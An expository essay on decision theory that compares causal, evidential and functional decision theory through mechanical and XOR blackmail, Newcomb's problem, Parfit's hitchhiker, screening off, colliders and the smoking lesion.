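# Deciding after the threat has been seen: screening off and acausal reasoning in decision theory

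## The problem: a choice made after the opponent has acted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its possible acts, given its beliefs and values. Game theory studies the same question when the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. One dispute in both fields concerns an agent (the target) who learns that an opponent (the threatener) has already threatened it. Nothing the target does now can undo the threat. But threateners choose their targets, and one who expected this target to refuse the demand would probably not have threatened it. Theorists of rational choice disagree about whether that gives the target any reason to refuse after the threat has been made.

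### Mechanical blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a stripped-down case. The threatener holds information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. It stops only if the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if, and only if, she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the demand. Her predictions about the target are perfect. When the program starts, it automatically sends the target a letter, and the letter has arrived.

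| Course of events | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The program never starts | 0 | 0 |
| The program starts and the target pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| The program starts and the target refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The dollar figures stand for utility, so they already reflect everything the target cares about, including any satisfaction it would get from defying a blackmailer.

In ordinary blackmail, the target can hope that the threatener is bluffing, since carrying out the threat would hurt her too. This unusual setup leaves her no later decision to make, so she cannot be bluffing. Because she would also be hurt, she has a reason to forecast how the target will respond before she acts, and the forecast makes her decision depend on what the target is like.

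Mechanical blackmail is based on a case that Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call counterfactual blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their case, a researcher has obtained the source code of an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. She can deploy a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent wires her $100 million within a day. The two cases have the same structure, but refusing costs about 1.5 times as much as paying in counterfactual blackmail and a thousand times as much in mechanical blackmail.

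### Three moments

Arguments about threats often go wrong by mixing up the times at which the target might be choosing.

Before the threatener makes her forecast, the target can still influence it. The target might put its money out of its own reach or, if it is a piece of software, rewrite its code so that it cannot pay. Such a binding commitment causes her to predict refusal, which prevents the threat. Hardly anyone disputes that the target should commit if doing so requires little sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even agents who would pay once threatened would give something up beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

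After the threat but before the harm, the target has received the letter and the 24 hours have started. The target can pay or refuse, but it can no longer influence the forecast, which the threatener made before she started the program.

Once the threatener has published the material, the agent gains nothing by paying. Its only remaining choice may be whether to retaliate, which would also do the agent some harm. Retaliation cannot reverse the publication, though a threatener who had foreseen the retaliation might have held back.

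"Be the kind of agent who refuses" is plainly good advice before the forecast. We need a separate argument to determine whether it is also good advice for a target who already has the letter.

The agent's early opportunity closes when the threatener gathers information about it, which may happen well before any demand. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a variant called retro blackmail. The researcher steals a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to deploy the virus. No threat exists yet, but in one respect the agent is already choosing late, because rewriting itself cannot change the stolen copy, from which she has to work out whether the agent would rewrite itself.

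### Predictors, policies and branches

In this literature, a predictor is an opponent who acts on a forecast of what the target would do. She might read the target's source code, run a simulation, or know the target well. Her forecast can be imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the same kind of problem arises when programmers can tell with 90% accuracy whether their own system will cooperate with them.

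The threatener makes her forecast before any letter exists, so she has to predict what the target would do if it received one. Her forecast describes a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the target might make. In mechanical blackmail, the target observes either a letter or no letter and has to decide only if it gets a letter, so the two relevant policies are to pay if threatened and to refuse if threatened. A target can have a policy of refusing even if it is never threatened.

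An example with 20,000 targets shows how policy and threat are related. Half of them would pay on receiving the letter and half would refuse. The threatener recognises every payer, but she mistakes one refuser in 10,000 for a payer. She therefore sends 10,001 letters, 10,000 to payers and one to a refuser, and the other 9,999 refusers receive nothing.

Now read those figures as the probabilities of a single target that does not know which kind it is. The probability of X conditional on Y is

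P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y),

provided that P(Y) is not zero. Before the post arrives, the probability of a threat is 1 conditional on being a payer and 0.0001 conditional on being a refuser. An agent that then observes something replaces its old probabilities with probabilities conditional on the observation. For a target that has read the letter, the probability that the threatener made a threat is 1, and it remains 1 if we add that the target pays, or that it refuses. The quiet lives of the 9,999 have become counterfactual branches: courses of events that the observation has ruled out.

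The threatener's small error rate means that both paying and refusing remain possible after the letter arrives. If the threatener never erred, a target that knew this could deduce from the letter that it was going to pay, and refusing after receiving the letter would be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a version with a fallible threatener.

### Screening off

The change that the letter makes is an instance of a more general pattern. C screens off A from B when, given C, learning A no longer changes the probability of B:

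P(B | A and C) = P(B | C).

The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who used it to analyse correlations between events that do not cause one another. One of his examples is a small travelling theatre troupe, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and on one night in ten the food is tainted. After tainted food each of them falls ill with probability 0.8, and after sound food with probability 0.1. Overall, then, each is ill with probability

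0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

Both actors are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the roughly 2.9% (0.17 squared) expected if their illnesses were unrelated. Someone who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 0.17 to about 0.43 (0.073 divided by 0.17).

Suppose instead that the restaurant has already admitted that the food was tainted. The probability that she is ill is now 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when news arrives that he is ill. His illness was evidence about hers only because it was evidence that the food was tainted, which is already known.

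A causal graph represents this kind of structure with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. No path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In the troupe's graph, an arrow runs from the food to each actor. The Markov condition connects such a graph to probabilities. Under this condition, once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, only its direct and indirect effects can give further information about it. This implies the screening off just described for the troupe. The condition is an assumption, not a theorem of probability, and it can fail if the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables.

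In the causal graph for mechanical blackmail, the target's disposition (roughly, its policy and whatever in its make-up produces it) influences the threatener's forecast. The forecast determines whether the program starts, and starting the program leads to the letter. The disposition and the letter together lead to the act, and the program and the act together determine what each party loses. No arrow runs from the act back to the forecast. Like the tainted food, the disposition is a common cause, here of the threat and the payment, which is why the two go together so reliably across the 20,000 targets.

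The restaurant's admission in the theatre case revealed the common cause, whereas the letter reveals one of its effects, the threat itself, so the target may remain unsure of its own disposition. This hardly matters for the probability of the threat. The target's act could have been evidence about whether the threatener would make the threat, but the target has already seen her make it, so the act provides no further evidence on that question, which makes this about as simple as screening off gets.

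### Two rules for choosing

An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Under both established theories of rational choice, an agent should maximise expected value, but the theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on taking it and on everything observed. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent picks the act *a* that maximises

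E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a).

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Here the agent picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).

V is the value of the outcome, E is the expectation, and x is what the agent has observed. The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It means setting a variable to a chosen value, recalculating everything downstream of it, and leaving everything else unchanged.

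For example, a storm is more probable conditional on the mercury in a barometer falling, because a drop in atmospheric pressure tends to cause both. But forcing the mercury down by hand doesn't affect the weather, so the probability of a storm doesn't change under *do*(mercury falls).

The observation x appears in both formulas, so under either rule the target takes the letter into account before comparing paying with refusing. EDT also needs both acts to have positive probability given the letter, since otherwise one of the conditional expectations is undefined. This is another reason to let the threatener be slightly fallible.

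### The question, with reputation set aside

A familiar reason for refusing blackmail is that paying today invites further demands, while refusing and taking the loss may deter them. This reasoning raises no puzzle. It is entirely causal, since the refusal affects what later threateners believe and their beliefs affect what they do, so a follower of CDT can accept it.

Whether deterring later demands justifies refusing depends on the amounts involved. In mechanical blackmail, refusing costs the target $999,000 more than paying, so the target would have to expect to deter more than 999 later demands of $1,000 to come out ahead. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, refusing could cost as little as $50 million more than paying, and deterring a single demand for $100 million would more than cover that. A reader who feels sure that the trading agent should refuse may simply be thinking of the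 later demands that refusing would deter.

We can exclude reputation by assuming that the encounter is one-off. The two parties will never meet again, nobody else will learn how the target responded, and no later threatener will base her forecast on this episode. These assumptions don't affect the forecast in the story, because it never relied on a record of past behaviour. Mechanical blackmail is puzzling because of the connection between the target's disposition and a threat made before the target acts, whereas reputation connects an act to later threats.

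Once the target has received the letter, the threat has probability 1 whether the target pays or refuses. In this branch, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The only reasons to refuse come from branches where the threatener foresaw a refusal and made no threat, and the target now assigns those branches probability zero. The remaining question is whether the target's choice can still matter because of what happens in those branches.

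Soares and Fallenstein observe that people who hear the story from outside may well conclude that the agent should not pay, because whether it would pay determines whether the blackmail happens. A target that starts from the letter will wish the threat had never come but, since it has, will pay because that is cheaper. CDT and EDT both support this second line of reasoning. If they are right, anyone who has such a program and can predict a follower of either theory well enough can collect $1,000 from it. Refusing is also costly for the one refuser in 10,000 who does get a letter, since it must give up $999,000 for the sake of events it knows did not happen.

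## Why causal and evidential reasoning give in once the threat has been seen

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that once the letter has arrived, followers of both CDT and EDT pay, because refusing would cost $999,000 more. But followers of the two theories stop taking the threatener's forecast into account at different times.

### When each theory drops the forecast

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two rules so that they differ in a single term. They divide whatever the agent is unsure of into K, the factors that its act does not influence, and C, the factors that its act does influence. With u for the value of an outcome, the value of an act A under EDT is

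Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A).

The formula for CDT is the same except that P(K) replaces P(K | A). So under EDT, but not CDT, the act counts as evidence about things it does not influence.

The example of the 20,000 targets, in which the threatener sends a letter to every payer and to one refuser in 10,000, shows how this affects the forecast. Suppose a target irrevocably instructs its bank either to pay any such demand or to refuse it. The threatener foresees these instructions as accurately as she foresaw payments. The expected results depend on when the target gives the instruction.

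| When the target instructs its bank | CDT: pay | CDT: refuse | EDT: pay | EDT: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | −$1,000 | −$100 | −$1,000 | −$100 |
| After the forecast, with the post unopened | −$500 | −$500,050 | −$1,000 | −$100 |
| After reading the letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

An instruction given before the forecast influences what the threatener predicts. An instruction to pay makes a threat certain, while an instruction to refuse brings one on with probability 0.0001. The expected loss from refusing is therefore 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100, and both theories favour refusing.

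Once the threatener has made her forecast, it belongs among the factors K. A follower of CDT who has not yet opened the post gives the threat a probability of 10,001 in 20,000 and holds that figure fixed while comparing the two instructions. The instruction matters only if a threat is waiting, and in that case paying costs less. For a follower of EDT, the instruction is still evidence about the forecast, so the figures are the same as before.

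Once the target has read the letter, the probability that the program has started is 1, whether or not we condition on the act, so P(K | A) and P(K) no longer differ. CDT stops treating the forecast as a reason to refuse when the threatener makes the forecast, and EDT stops when the target learns of the threat.

### Newcomb's problem, with opaque and transparent boxes

The best-known problem about predictors, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, shows the same effect of an observation on EDT. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A visibly holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

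Under EDT, taking box B alone is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and taking both boxes is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

Under CDT, let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. The choice does not influence p, so one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth

p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

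Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p may be.

In Gary Drescher's variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, box B is transparent as well. The predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Once the agent sees the $1,000,000, the probability that box B is full is 1 conditional on either act, so under both theories one box is worth $1,000,000 and two boxes $1,001,000.

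A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not it can see into box B. A follower of EDT takes only box B when it can't see inside, but switches to taking both when it can, even though the amounts of money and the predictor's accuracy haven't changed. It switches whether box B is full or empty. If box B is empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only box B yields nothing, so it takes both.

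A competent predictor will foresee this and leave box B empty for followers of either theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory, whose followers take only box B even when they can see that it is full.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent who will foreseeably pay does badly in mechanical blackmail but well in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. In the hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 for her on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

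Once the agent is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing. A follower of CDT keeps the money because paying cannot affect a lift that is already over. A follower of EDT also keeps it, because the agent already knows it got the lift, and paying would be evidence only that it is $1,000 poorer. An agent that can foresee that it won't pay cannot honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave it behind.

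If she misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, an agent who would pay expects to lose

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

whereas one who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem. In both, someone gives a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to agents who would give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how the problems are presented. The Newcomb story emphasizes the cash left in a box, while the hitchhiker story emphasizes death in the desert, and a hitchhiker who didn't pay would also be betraying someone who had saved its life.

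Most people care about keeping a promise to a rescuer, so the betrayal is more than a detail of presentation. If the $1,000 already accounts for everything the agent cares about, as the sums in mechanical blackmail do, then it includes gratitude and honesty, and paying is still a loss. Anyone who would still pay the driver on those terms disagrees with both theories.

### What follows from having seen the threat

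The case for paying the blackmailer requires more than the fact that the target has seen the threat. Treating that fact as sufficient confuses a trivial claim with a substantive one.

An observed fact trivially cannot covary with the act. For any fact F, if P(F) = 1, then P(F | A) = 1 for every act A with positive probability, because A without F has probability zero.

The substantive claim is that, once the target has seen the threat, the target's act gives no further evidence about anything that matters except what the act influences. This is true in mechanical blackmail, because the forecast affects the target's losses only by starting the program, and the target knows that the program has started. It can be false if something the target has not observed also depends on what kind of agent the target is.

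Suppose that two threateners have studied the target independently. As in Soares and Fallenstein's case, paying a threatener costs the target $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. Both threateners predicted last week whether the target would pay. Each threatens everyone who would pay and one in 10,000 of those who would refuse, and neither will learn how the target responds to the other. The target responds to all such letters in the same way. One letter has arrived, and the other, if there is one, will come tomorrow.

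Under EDT, paying shows that a second demand is on its way, for a total loss of $200 million. Refusing shows that a second demand is very unlikely, for a total expected loss of

$150 million + 0.0001 × $150 million = $150.015 million.

So a follower of EDT refuses a threat it has seen, because refusing is evidence about a threat it has not seen. A follower of CDT pays, because paying is $50 million cheaper and its choice today does not influence the second forecast. Neither calculation involves reputation.

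An observation can even create a connection that was not there before. In XOR blackmail, for instance, once the target has read the letter, whether it pays is evidence about whether its house has termites.

### Paying for commitments and for blindfolds

Followers of both theories can calculate in advance what giving in will cost them. In the bank example, an irrevocable instruction to refuse cuts the expected loss from $1,000 to $100, so it is worth up to $900. A follower of CDT will pay that much before the forecast, but after the forecast would pay to avoid being bound. A follower of EDT will still pay up to $900 after the forecast, until it reads the letter.

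Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue against both theories. If it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, they argue, it should also be rational to refuse predictably without being bound, which saves the resources that binding would take. They add that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would, by CDT's own standards, stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for problems already under way. They report that two causal theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational.

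The argument from commitment needs a premise that causal theorists reject. A commitment made early enough causes the threatener to predict a refusal, but an unforced refusal after the letter does not. If acts are judged by their effects, it is consistent to recommend the commitment and not the refusal. Burgess accordingly splits Newcomb's problem into two stages. The agent should commit to taking one box before the predictor has gathered her information, but should take both if it has missed that chance.

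EDT is harder to defend in this way. An agent that follows it changes its mind about refusing when it opens an envelope, even though opening the envelope doesn't change what refusing would cause.

As a result, a follower of EDT will sometimes pay to remain ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of box B before the choice unless the agent gives them $1. The agent knows that, because it follows EDT, it will take both boxes if it looks, whatever it sees, and only box B if it doesn't look. The predictor has probably foreseen whichever it does. If she is 99% accurate, looking has an expected value of $11,000 and not looking has an expected value of $990,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. The equivalent in the blackmail case is to have one's post burnt unread, which amounts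 to refusing in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a supposedly rational agent should expect information to harm it. Their worry draws on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, whose proof Ahmed and Salow set out in *Don't Look Now*. Good assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by conditioning on what it learns. After any observation, the agent can still choose the act that looked best beforehand, or switch if the observation makes another act better. A free observation therefore never lowers expected utility and may raise it.

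For example, an even-money bet of $1 on a horse with a 50% chance of winning has an expected value of zero. Suppose a free tip is equally likely to move that chance to 80% or to 20%. An agent that hears the tip first will bet only if the chance rises to 80%, where the bet has an expected value of 60 cents, so listening is worth 30 cents on average.

In the proof, the horse has the same overall chance whether or not the agent listens. This condition fails for an agent that follows EDT in front of the boxes. Looking does not change what is in box B, but an agent that decides to look will take both boxes, so the decision to look is evidence that box B is empty.

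Isaacs and Levinstein do not consider this EDT's worst problem, because paying the $1 prevents the agent from later making a choice that it now considers a mistake. They are more critical of EDT in a case they devised, where a prisoner pays $1 to make a warning light uninformative even though no later decision depends on the light.

Ahmed and Salow doubt that free information is always worth having, even when there are no predictors. They imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, whose position an observer can judge only to within one place either way. The observer can buy two bets, which cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd position, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even position. If the hand is at 53, an observer who looks can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. An observer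 who looks will buy the losing bet wherever the hand is, so it is better not to look.

Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example depends on a disputed view, that one can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. They propose replacing Good's advice with a rule that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and look only when looking is a way of doing that. A follower of EDT would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking would not make its act depend on what is in box B. By this standard, it is entitled to decline to look.

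### Do these cases reward irrationality?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the complaints about commitments and blindfolds get their force from a simpler complaint, that followers of CDT and EDT end up worse off. The standard reply, which they attribute to Joyce, to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and to David Lewis, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational dispositions, and we should not think less of a rational agent for meeting someone who penalises rationality. After all, for any rule, one can invent a problem that rewards it. If a predictor enriches people who always choose the alphabetically first act, their wealth does not show that the rule is good.

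Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor responds to how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. The blackmailer is like Newcomb's predictor, since she spares anyone she expects to refuse, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, though they concede that they have no precise definition.

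Counting losses among the 20,000 targets does not settle this dispute, because the result depends on which targets are counted. Every payer loses $1,000. Refusers lose $100 on average across all the targets, but the only refuser among the 10,001 who receive letters loses $1,000,000. The causal theorist compares agents who face the same situation, which excludes the refusers who received no letter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ways of deciding across everyone who uses them, because how an agent decides partly determines which situation it faces.

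Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a case that favours causal decision theory. An agent must take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which contain equal amounts of money. A reliable predictor put $100 in each box if she predicted that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 in each if she predicted Righty. EDT values Lefty at $90 more than Righty, so an agent who follows it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think the agent was wasting money, since Righty contains exactly as much. Gallow concludes that Lefty seems better because the agent mistakes control over their beliefs about the money for control over the money itself.

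A friend who knew that the blackmailer's program was running would likewise tell the target to pay. But Gallow's test relies on the judgment of someone who already knows the facts. A friend asked before the forecast would hope that the target was going to refuse, and the dispute is over which friend the target should listen to.

### When the agent has seen an effect of its own act

The target's act does not influence the fact reported in the blackmail letter. If the observation is instead an effect of the act, a follower of CDT cannot treat what it has observed as fixed. Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, such as knowledge from the truthful report of an oracle or a time traveller. Foreknowledge may be impossible, but an agent could still have reason to take seriously the possibility of having it.

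Two of Gallow's cases show the difference. In one, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and an oracle announces that the coin will land tails. Betting does not influence the coin, so the agent can treat tails as fixed and decline the bet.

In the other case, the agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and the agent wins $90 if it lands heads and loses $90 if it lands tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and the agent neither wins nor loses money by flipping it. The oracle announces that whichever coin the agent flips will land tails.

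Tails now has probability 1, just as the threat does once the letter has arrived, but the agent's choice influences how the flip turns out. If the agent is going to flip the white coin, the oracle's news is about that coin and gives no information about the black one, which would have been worth

2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30.

If it is going to flip the black coin, it will lose $90. Let c be its probability of flipping the black coin. Under CDT, flipping the black coin is then worth

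$30 × (1 − c) − $90 × c = $30 − $120c,

and flipping the white coin is worth nothing. The black coin is the better choice if c is below 25%, and the white coin is better if c is above it. Gallow considers it a fault in CDT that its verdict can depend on what the agent expects to do, but an old fault, which also arises without foreknowledge.

Foreknowledge also makes it matter whether a causal theorist updates on the evidence before or after supposing the agent acts. Suppose Santa has given a toy to either the agent or its sister and a lump of coal to the other. The agent must put a purely decorative sticker on one of the two gifts, and the oracle announces that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. Before the announcement, all four combinations of toy and sticker placement were equally likely.

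If the agent updates first, it concludes that the toy and the sticker are either both on its own side or both on its sister's. Supposing that the sticker goes elsewhere does not move the toy, so it makes no difference where the sticker goes. If the agent first supposes that it puts the sticker on its own gift and then updates, it becomes certain that the toy is its own. Christopher Hitchcock's version of the theory uses this second order and requires an agent who wants the toy to put the sticker on its own gift. Gallow defends the first order, arguing that the sticker does not change what Santa gave.

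Gallow also proves that the two orders agree whenever the evidence does not concern effects of the act. The blackmail letter does not concern effects of the target's act, so the target's figures of −$1,000 and −$1,000,000 are the same in either order.

Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, identifies a problem with Hitchcock's order. A choice is exotic when the agent has evidence about its outcome. In Stern's example, taken from Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A homeowner's crystal ball shows that her own door will be down tomorrow. She could kick it down herself, but would hurt her foot. If she doesn't, the burglar probably will. If she does, her kick explains the broken door, and the probability of a burglary falls to 1 in 1,000.

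The broken door is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes that become correlated once its value is known. Kicking the door would be evidence against a burglary but would not prevent one, so a causal theorist should see no reason to kick it. Yet on Hitchcock's order, a homeowner who dreads burglary enough should kick it.

Stern has the homeowner deliberate as if something unrelated to her or the burglar were going to bring the door down, so that her kick gives no information about the burglar. The drawback is that she has to reason from a supposition she doesn't believe, and Stern accepts that this departs from the usual way of updating on evidence. Stern justifies this by arguing that someone making a genuine choice must treat that choice as irrelevant to whatever she already takes as settled. Gallow's order gives the same answer without a special rule, because supposing that she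 kicks leaves the burglar's plans unchanged.

Gallow and Stern disagree about effects that the agent could still prevent. Stern describes someone who would enjoy smoking and learns from an oracle that her lungs will blacken. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, so Stern concludes that she may as well smoke. Gallow also assumes that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. In that case, the would-be smoker knows that her lungs will blacken if she is in fact going to smoke, but not that they will blacken whatever she does, and abstaining would protect her.

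The same disagreement can arise in mechanical blackmail. Suppose the target has read the letter, and then a crystal ball shows it the incriminating material on tomorrow's front page. On Stern's approach, publication is settled and paying would only waste $1,000, so the target should refuse. On Gallow's approach, the material is going to be published only because the target is going to refuse. Paying would still stop the program, so the target should pay and lose confidence in the crystal ball as it does.

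## When the observation creates a correlation

Reading the letter in mechanical blackmail stops the target's act from being evidence about the threat. But observing a collider, such as the broken door in Stern's burglary case, can make an act evidence about something previously unrelated to it.

### Colliders

A car will not start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Suppose each fault occurs on one morning in ten, independently of the other. A driver who checks the fuel gauge before turning the key learns nothing about the battery.

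Now the driver turns the key and the car does not start. This happens on 19% of mornings (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so the probability of a flat battery rises from 10% to about 53% (0.1 divided by 0.19). If the gauge then shows fuel in the tank, the battery must be flat. If the gauge shows an empty tank, that is enough to explain the failure, and the probability of a flat battery falls back to 10%.

The failure to start is a collider because the arrows from its two causes meet there. In the theatre troupe, the arrows run from the tainted food to the two illnesses, which are correlated until someone learns about the food. The car's two faults are uncorrelated until someone learns that it will not start. Learning this rules out the mornings on which the car started, but does not change the battery or the tank.

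Some staircase lights give an even tighter correlation. They have one switch at the bottom of the stairs and one at the top, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone who looks at the bottom switch learns nothing about the top one unless they can also see the light. Once they see that the light is on, they can work out the position of either switch from the other, even though moving the bottom switch would not move the top one.

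### XOR blackmail

"Exactly one of the two" is what logicians call exclusive or, abbreviated XOR. Soares and Fallenstein built a decision problem on it, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell with termites. The target has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. Say the probability that the rumour is true is 1%. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether it is true, and forecasts whether the target would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

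- the house is sound and the target will pay;
- the house has termites and the target will refuse.

The letter explains all this and asks for the money. It has arrived, and the predictor is never wrong.

In *termite dilemma*, a short article on the case, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail". The predictor did not put the termites there, and she does not threaten to do anything if the target refuses. But the target still has to choose after seeing an action that an opponent based on a forecast.

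Imagine 20,000 homeowners who have all heard such a rumour. Half would pay on receiving the letter, and half would refuse.

| | Sound house | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 9,900, who get a letter | 100, who get no letter |
| Would refuse | 9,900, who get no letter | 100, who get a letter |

Before the letters arrive, the probability of termites is 1% both for homeowners who would pay and for those who would refuse, so a homeowner's disposition gives no information about whether the house has termites. Among the 10,000 who receive letters, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has termites. The letter is a collider because the condition of the house and the homeowner's disposition both cause it.

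A follower of EDT who has read the letter compares a loss of $1,000 if it pays with a loss of $1,000,000 if it refuses, and so it pays. Over all cases, however, payers lose an average of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

while refusers lose

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The $990 difference is the money that payers with sound houses send to the predictor. The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) would put the payers' loss at $11,000, because it also charges $1,000 to payers who have termites and so receive no letter. The gap is far wider in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where a trading agent gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. Payers lose $100.2 million on average, and refusers lose $0.6 million.

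As in mechanical blackmail, a follower of EDT would give up as much as $990 before the post arrived to bind itself to refuse. At that point, being bound to pay would be no evidence about termites, since paying becomes evidence only once the letter has arrived.

A target who follows CDT refuses because paying does not get rid of termites. CDT treats the state of the house as fixed, like the contents of box B in Newcomb's problem, so refusing costs $1,000 less no matter how likely the target thinks termites are.

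Yudkowsky and Soares agree with CDT's refusal to pay but find its reasoning odd. A CDT agent whose house has termites believes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would still have been infested, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. Functional decision theory (FDT) also refuses, because the state of the house does not depend on the output of the target's decision procedure. FDT refuses in both mechanical blackmail and XOR blackmail, EDT pays in both, and CDT pays only in mechanical blackmail.

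There are as many infested houses among the payers as among the refusers. Among people who get the letter, however, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, which seems to vindicate EDT. This comparison leaves out the 100 payers with termites, because they get no letter. In mechanical blackmail, being a refuser prevents most threats, whereas here it changes only the circumstances in which the letter comes. The predictor can look for followers of EDT with sound houses and collect $1,000 from each. Yudkowsky points out in his article that a refuser who gets the letter has received a free and reliable warning about termites.

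### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts for being signs of good outcomes, even when they do nothing to bring those outcomes about. Critics have often used the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, to make this charge. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% develop the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

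Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, abstaining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent should abstain. Under CDT it should smoke, since abstaining does not remove a lesion.

In the 1980s Ellery Eells answered on behalf of EDT with what became known as the tickle defence. The lesion influences the choice only by producing a craving, and an agent can notice its craving before it chooses. Once it has felt this "tickle", smoking tells it nothing more:

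P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving).

This is screening off by self-knowledge. In this world anyone with the craving has the lesion, so the agent now has a 99% probability of cancer whether or not it smokes. Abstaining is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and smoking is worth $11,000. EDT therefore recommends smoking. An agent without the craving has no reason to smoke.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed a different repair that also relies on self-knowledge. He distinguished deciding on an act from carrying it out, and required a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. Suppose an agent has decided to abstain. The decision is good evidence that it has no lesion, but since the agent already has that evidence, smoking after all would gain $1,000 and reveal nothing more about the lesion. Abstaining is therefore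 not ratifiable. Smoking is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided to smoke already has evidence that it has the lesion, and going back on the decision would not change that.

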